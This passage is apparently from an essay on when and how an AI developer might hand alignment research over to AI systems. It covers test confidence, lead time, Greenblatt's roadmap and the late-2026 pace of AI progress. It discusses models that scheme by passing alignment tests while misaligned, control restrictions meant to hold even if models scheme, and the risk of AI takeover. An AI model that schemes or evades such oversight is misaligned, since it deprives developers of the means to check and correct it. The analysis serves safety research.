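The 76% figure assumes that alignment fits on a single scale, that the test is right on average, and that no level of alignment was more likely than another before the test. If instead systems built this way usually have an alignment of about 60, with a standard deviation of 10, a measurement of 80 suggests a true level of about 70, and the chance of passing the threshold falls to 50%.

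Picking the best of many attempts causes a similar error. If a developer tests ten versions that all have a true alignment of 70, the highest score will be about 85 on average. The calculation would give that version an 86% chance of passing, although its real chance is 50%. The repeated training runs in Epoch's experiment inflated the agents' scores in much the same way.

The errors may also be correlated, because a mistaken theory of how AI systems behave could lead a developer both to overrate its system and to underestimate the threshold. If the two errors were always the same size, the score needed for 95% confidence would rise from 93 to 103, which is above the top of the scale.

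Scheming is a worse problem, because a schemer's score doesn't vary at random around its true alignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is a schemer and does as well on the tests as an honest system. The chance that a system scoring 80 meets the threshold then falls from 76% to 68%, and no score can raise it above 90%. A safety margin can't solve this problem, so the developer needs separate evidence that the system isn't scheming.

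### Who should have to prove what?

Lukas Finnveden, who has estimated how much alignment research AI could do during a pause, points out that being confident a system is safe is a higher bar than the system being safe. Suppose the threshold in the example is 70 and the system's true alignment is 75. A developer who insisted on 95% confidence would require a score of at least 93, which the system would get in fewer than one test in 25, so the developer would almost always reject a system that was good enough.

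A stricter rule rejects more good systems, and a looser one accepts more bad ones. In product testing, ISO/IEC (2012), a guide from two international standards bodies, calls accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The limit for acceptance can balance the two. For a handoff, let *C* be the harm from trusting a bad system and *D* the harm from holding back a good one. If nothing else matters, handing over is worthwhile only when the chance that the system is good enough is greater than

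*C* / (*C* + *D*)

If trusting a bad system is three times as harmful as holding back a good one, the chance that the system is good must be above 75% to justify trusting it, and the system that scored 80 just passes. If trusting a bad system is 19 times as harmful, the chance must be above 95%. At 199 times, it must be above 99.5%, and no score on the 100-point scale is high enough.

Leike argued when he was at OpenAI that developers always bear the burden of proving that a new system is sufficiently aligned. A developer can't shift that burden by asking critics to show that something has changed since the last system. This seems right for a company deciding on its own, because the company gets much of the benefit of going ahead while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Waiting has downsides too, including lost lead time, so people who fear a reckless rival will accept a lower chance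 of success.

A burden of proof that nobody can meet with current methods amounts to a ban on every handoff, however well aligned the system is. That may be the right policy, but people who want it should defend it as a ban rather than present it as a test that some system might pass.

### Improve as much as possible, or set a pass mark?

Because nobody knows what level of alignment is sufficient, Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research advises developers in a hurry to improve alignment as much as possible instead of aiming for a fixed level. He also notes that they may be able to make a system more suitable for safety research even when they can't tell whether it is good enough.

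The slope supports this advice, since any improvement raises the chance of success. But Greenblatt still wants developers to keep measuring, because they have to judge whether handing over has become better than the alternatives. He says in an ideal world, developers would have to make something like a safety case before each further gain in capability, but he doesn't expect this to happen.

The case for an explicit pass mark is that other people can check it. Any company can say that it did as well as possible. A company under pressure can also persuade itself that its next model is safe because all the earlier ones were, or that a slightly more capable model is worth the risk because it would speed up safety research. A company can still lower its standards after writing down a mark, but the change is easier to see. Because Anthropic had published its threshold for accelerated AI progress,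 thezvi could argue that the company should have applied it sooner. Conitzer observes that people can partly choose whether they face a sharp decision, because they can define a red line.

Experiments on climate cooperation provide some evidence that a known threshold helps people act. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold paid in at least $120, compared with 30% of those that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Two other sets of groups started with the wide range and received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Of the groups whose range narrowed to $84–156, 40% reached $120, as did 70% of those whose range narrowed to $108–132. With only ten groups of each kind, neither improvement over the groups that kept the wide range was statistically significant.

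*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives a reason for the difference. If everyone knows the threshold, each player gains by paying as long as enough others pay, because together they prevent the catastrophe. If the threshold is uncertain enough, each player does better by letting the others pay. Earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review also found that players who knew the threshold mostly kept their pledges, whereas those who didn't know it paid less than they had promised.

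This evidence applies more directly to an agreement between companies than to one company's decision. The experimenters also told the players where the real threshold was, but a company doesn't learn where it is by setting a pass mark of 93. If the mark is too low, every company could meet it and still fall short of the real threshold. Companies might also train their systems to do well on the test, or stop improving them once they pass.

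Only 20% of the groups that received the narrow warning paid in $132, or $22 each, which would have guaranteed their safety. The groups' average payment was $124, close to the middle of the range. A developer that aimed for its best guess of the threshold would likewise have only about an even chance of being above it. A pass mark could help prevent this mistake, but it should include the safety margin from the start.

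Greenblatt's advice works well for choosing what research to do next, because that choice doesn't require knowing how much alignment is enough. But handing over is a yes-or-no decision, often made under pressure, so a minimum level of alignment set in advance is more useful there. The developer should be free to raise that minimum when new evidence comes in, but should need the agreement of people outside the company to lower it.

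## When should the handoff happen?

The longer a developer works on alignment before handing over safety research, the less likely the handoff is to fail. But waiting is also dangerous, because in the meantime a rival might build a worse system or thieves might steal the developer's models. The best time for the handoff depends on how quickly further work lowers the chance of failure and how quickly the risks of waiting add up.

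### An example with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's system has a 50% chance of being below the alignment threshold today. Further work reduces this chance, fast at first and then more slowly, to 0.5 · e^(−*t*/6) after *t* months. Until the handoff, there is also a 3% chance each month of a catastrophe from outside. The developer succeeds if it gets through the wait and its system is then above the threshold, so its chance of success is

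0.97^*t* · (1 − 0.5 · e^(−*t*/6))

Handing over at once gives a 50% chance of success. The first month of work lowers the chance of being below the threshold by almost 8 percentage points, which is well worth a 3% risk of a catastrophe from outside. After seven months, another month would lower it by only 2.4 points, so the developer should hand over then, with about a 68% chance of success. After two years, the system would almost certainly be above the threshold, but an outside catastrophe would probably have happened already, so the chance of success would be only 48%.

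| Outside risk per month | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 months | 97% |
| 1% | 13 months | 83% |
| 3% | 7 months | 68% |
| 10% | 1.5 months | 52% |

The developer doesn't have to find the exact best month for the handoff. When the outside risk is 3%, any wait between five and ten months comes within two points of the best result. Cutting that risk to 1% adds 15 points, far more than the developer could gain by moving the handoff by a month or two.

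Suppose the work in the example is less effective than the developer hoped, because 20 of the original 50 points come from a kind of scheming that no amount of the same work will remove. The best wait at 3% then falls to about five months, and the chance of success to 58%. The developer hands over sooner even though its system is worse, because the extra months achieve less. That makes sense only if waiting and handing over are its only options, so a real developer that learned this should look for another.

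### How much research fits into the lead?

For a leading developer, much of the outside risk arrives when a rival catches up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

A few months could still allow a great deal of research. Lukas Finnveden imagined a cautious group that stops improving its AI just before further progress would be too dangerous, then puts every copy to work on alignment. He assumed that the group had trained the AI for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of 2023, and could run the copies on the same chips. Each month of lead would then give the group as much research as 15,000 researchers could do in 15 months.

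This result depends on how much text an AI has to produce to match one second of a researcher's work, a number Finnveden more or less made up. The total could be far smaller if people have to supervise the research closely. Theft would also wipe out the lead at once.

### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

In 2026, Greenblatt and a co-author drafted a plan for how an AI company could use a short lead, as a supplement to the scenario *AI 2040*. They assume that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover. They also assume that the leaders will be somewhat biased towards pressing on.

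The company prepares until AI makes its AI researchers about three times as productive. It then keeps building more capable models and uses them for safety work, under restrictions meant to prevent disaster even if the models are scheming. It stops at Min-H, the minimum handoff capability, which is the point where a system would be capable enough to take over safety research if it were also aligned. There it uses most of its lead to rule out scheming and make the AI better at conceptual research. Then it deliberately hands over the research, leaving some of the lead for the AI systems to use.

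The main reason to pause late is that a month of pause yields more safety research when AI can do more of the work. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt takes the speed-up in safety research to be the speed-up in capability research raised to the power 0.6. When AI makes capability research 3 times as fast, safety research is about 1.9 times as fast. When capability research is 15 times as fast, safety research is about 5 times as fast, so a month of pause yields more than two and a half times as much safety research as it would have at the earlier point. The same formula implies that safety research falls further behind capability research until the company pauses.

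Beyond Min-H, better models would help less, because the company would still have to wait for people to understand the research before relying on it. The models would also be more dangerous. The plan assumes that the company can keep its AI under control up to Min-H at an acceptable risk.

Greenblatt and his co-author list several exceptions. The company should slow down earlier if its restrictions will fail before Min-H, if its lead is long enough to allow pauses at several stages, or if its rival advances mainly by stealing its work, since slowing down then slows the rival too. It might go past Min-H if it had a method that reliably prevented scheming in stronger models, if it could control those models and get much more useful research out of them, or if it was aiming for an alternative to handoff, such as emulating human brains. In a desperate case, a safety team that can't stop its company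 from training stronger models may need those models' extra ability to finish even basic work.

They call this plan a very rough draft and write that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because the company has too little time to do the job properly. They expect real companies to do worse. A company might build models well beyond Min-H and put off any handoff because it wants people to stay involved. If its people then became too slow to follow events, the company would have made the handoff without deciding to.

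Rivals would still be a danger after a successful handoff, and the AI systems would have to deal with them. The roadmap lists four ways to do this: give the rivals an alignment method that takes few resources, stay ahead of them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Sabotage could go as far as the leading company taking over the world, which most people would not count as success even if its AI stayed perfectly aligned.

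### Why not wait for a more capable system?

Greenblatt argues in his essay for Redwood Research that a developer should normally hand over to a system only slightly above the minimum ability, partly because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They also do less harm if someone steals or misuses them, and the developer has a better chance of keeping them under control while it prepares for the handoff.

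Greenblatt thinks it hardly matters that a stronger system might work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, because people will need at least a few months to make the first handoff safe, and those months are the bottleneck. The first systems can also decide for themselves when it is safe to build a faster successor.

The strength of this reply depends on how much work the first systems must do before they can build that successor. Work that would take humans two years would take the systems about five weeks at 20 times human speed and a day and a half at 500 times. That difference is small compared with months of preparation. Ten years of human work would take six months or about a week. Speed would matter a lot in that case, and a developer with a three-month lead would not have time to use the slower system.

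Greenblatt also wants this default to counter a bias he expects in companies. Handing safety research to AI sounds more frightening than training another model, so a company may keep training models and put off the work that would make a handoff safe. He would welcome companies slowing down to prepare, but he thinks delaying the handoff while models keep getting more capable is a bad tradeoff.

However, the minimum capability needed might be high. Safety research often provides little data, so an AI might have to learn from few examples as efficiently as a top expert. An AI that learned that well could also train on far more material than a person can study in a lifetime, and might soon be superhuman at most things. Greenblatt tentatively thinks AI systems can make up for less efficient learning with their other strengths. If they can't, even the weakest adequate system will be very dangerous.

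### How much time should the AI systems get?

After a handoff, the AI systems have to work on keeping their successors aligned and wise as well as making them more capable. Suppose a step in capability takes two weeks without the safety work. If the safety work takes as much effort as the capability work, the step takes four weeks. If it takes ten times as much, the high figure Greenblatt mentions, the step takes 22 weeks, and a rival could easily reach the same capability first.

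He expects this burden to become small eventually, partly because safety research benefits more than capability research when AI labour becomes plentiful but computing power does not. The systems could also gain time, for instance by persuading governments to act or by giving other developers better safety methods.

Greenblatt guesses that, with a good start and about a month of lead, they would have a better than 90% chance of success. If the chance of a good start is 60%, the overall chance is only about 54%. But if a month is nearly enough, the developer can spend most of its lead on getting the start right.

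The earlier example can show how to divide the lead. Alignment improves at the same rate as before, but the only outside risk is now a rival that catches up on a known date. Suppose well-aligned systems are certain to fail if they get no time, but have a 10% chance of running out of time with one month and a 1% chance with two.

| Lead time | Months spent before the handoff | Months left for the AI systems | Chance of success |
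|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 12 months | 9.9 | 2.1 | 90% |

When the lead grows from three months to twelve, less than one of the nine extra months goes to the AI systems, and the rest goes to preparation. A developer would not know these numbers in advance, so Greenblatt expects it would have to guess by comparing what another month of human work would add with what the AI systems could do in that month. He would not delay much over faults that somebody would notice before they did serious harm. If those were the main worry, people and AI systems could work side by side for a while and then decide whether to continue.

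### A calculation in favour of handing over early

In a forum post, one of Greenblatt's readers turned his ideas into a rough calculation. The scenario is that a responsible company learns a reckless rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself. To respond, the company would have to build extremely powerful AI safely. That might require progress in machine learning, philosophy and other fields that would take people 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long as the company has.

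AI systems that reason about conceptual questions as well as top experts might be just capable enough. They could think 50 times as fast as people. Expanding from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock by a factor of 3. Even using 10 rather than 20, the combined speedup would be a factor of 1,500, which leaves some room for error.

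Careful human checking would eliminate most of this speedup. The reader guesses that people with good tools could check AI research at perhaps 10 times the normal pace but not at 100 times, because understanding new ideas is about as hard as having them. At 10 times the normal pace, three months would yield two and a half years of progress, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the company needs. So the company has to stop checking most of the work, which leaves it with no protection against a schemer. It should use a weaker model because a weaker model is less likely to be a schemer.

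Delay can also lead to more delay. If the company waits too long, its current AI won't have time to finish the work. The company then has to train a stronger model, which uses up more of its lead, so it may need an even stronger one after that. Each new model is more likely to scheme than the last, and the company has less time to test it.

The reader lists many ways the argument could fail. Larger models might scheme less, for example if they learn so efficiently that developers can train them on fewer, better tasks. The company might not be responsible, or its leaders might use the AI to seize power, in which case better strategic reasoning would make things worse. An early disaster is also worse than a late one, because in the months between, the rival could suffer a setback or a government could intervene. More generally, the reader distrusts arguments with many uncertain steps and suspects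 that people would do better following simple rules, such as not doing things they expect to be catastrophic.

The workload estimate is the weakest step in the calculation. Nobody knows whether the task would take people 5 years or 125, and if it would take 5, the company could do half of it in three months with every result checked. The deadline matters just as much, because with two and a half years instead of three months, supervised AI could do 25 years of work at 10 times the normal pace. The calculation is a reasonable case both for an early handoff in an emergency and for preventing the emergency.

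### Slow down, keep checking, or never hand over

People who want to slow down reject the deadline itself. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains the group's view that getting the risk very low will take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China refused a deal, the United States would continue as slowly as it could without losing.

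Such cooperation could greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that risk at 7% in the most cooperative of five situations and 75% in the one where hardly anyone makes an effort. These are one researcher's guesses, but the gap is far larger than anything a developer could gain by choosing a better month for its handoff.

Slowing down may not be enough if nobody knows where the danger begins. Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the driver has to stop the car, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. The comparison fits that uncertainty, but it leaves out competing AI developers. Amodei wants to continue because he considers a pause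 infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Others would let development continue but always keep people in control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi reports that Leike has disavowed what one commentator calls a silent consensus among AI companies in favour of handing over. According to the same post, Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead to prevent misaligned ones from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will lose control on the present course. His approach would need a limit on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

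thezvi considers such plans unstable. On this view, everyone who builds superintelligence ends up handing over to it, whether or not they meant to, and the only alternative that isn't at least as bad is not to build it. Refusing has a price as well. Researchers who drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They still think the race is worse.

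In the forum calculation, if research checked by people runs at 10 times the normal pace and the problem needs 25 years of work at the normal pace, the work would take about two and a half years. A developer with a six-month lead doesn't have that much time on its own, so permanent human checking also depends on slowing the race between developers.

### Would companies spend the time on safety?

Every plan for using lead time well assumes that the company will use its AI for alignment research. Like Gao, one critic doubts this, because AI companies assign only a small minority of their human researchers to safety and will probably divide their AI researchers the same way. A rival will still be a few months behind, so companies will have the same excuse to focus on capabilities. The critic would believe a promise to switch to safety later if companies put it first today.

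A commenter replied that a small, constant share might be enough. If a company spends 5% of its research effort on alignment and AI multiplies all of its research by a hundred, alignment research also grows a hundredfold. But capability research grows by the same factor, so this doesn't answer Gao's worry that equal acceleration keeps whichever field is ahead in the lead. The commenter added that alignment could gain more because capability research depends heavily on computing power, so extra labour runs into a limit there sooner.

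The critic's evidence comes from companies whose models are not yet very dangerous, and companies might behave differently once the danger is obvious. But OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which is a reason not to count on that. Anthropic has taken a small step toward favoring safety work, with a 14-day waiting period that holds back capabilities research but exempts safety research.

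### The pace at the end of 2026

METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

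Anthropic staff using its strongest internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People may overestimate these gains, and faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount if researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

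METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details could show others how to go faster.

Faster progress makes a lead shorter. If a rival is a year behind at the old pace and then doubles its speed, it will take six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Faster progress also makes Min-H easier to overshoot. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. A plan to pause at a particular level of ability works only if the company notices when it gets there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*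 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Min-H itself may be close. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate suggests that AI able to build its own successors without people may be less than a year away. But the estimate could be wrong, progress could run into a bottleneck, or companies could choose to stop. If the extrapolation is right, a developer might have to decide about a handoff within about a year.

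Amodei (2026) had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. He also proposed that Congress require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

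Forecasters soon estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Forecast by | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence: 126 days |
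| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | full automation of AI research: about 2 months |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026) argue similarly in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they could share its mistakes. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

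Amodei called the six weeks very substantial for a company with a lead of a few months, and he and the forecasters could both be right. Six weeks may use up a good part of Anthropic's commercial lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The time would still be useful if the company spent it on alignment work, which in the example at the start of this section would cut the chance of being below the threshold from 50% to 39%. But Amodei hoped in September that a slower pace would give an extra year or two, and even a law imposing the 60-day wait on every company would add about four months.
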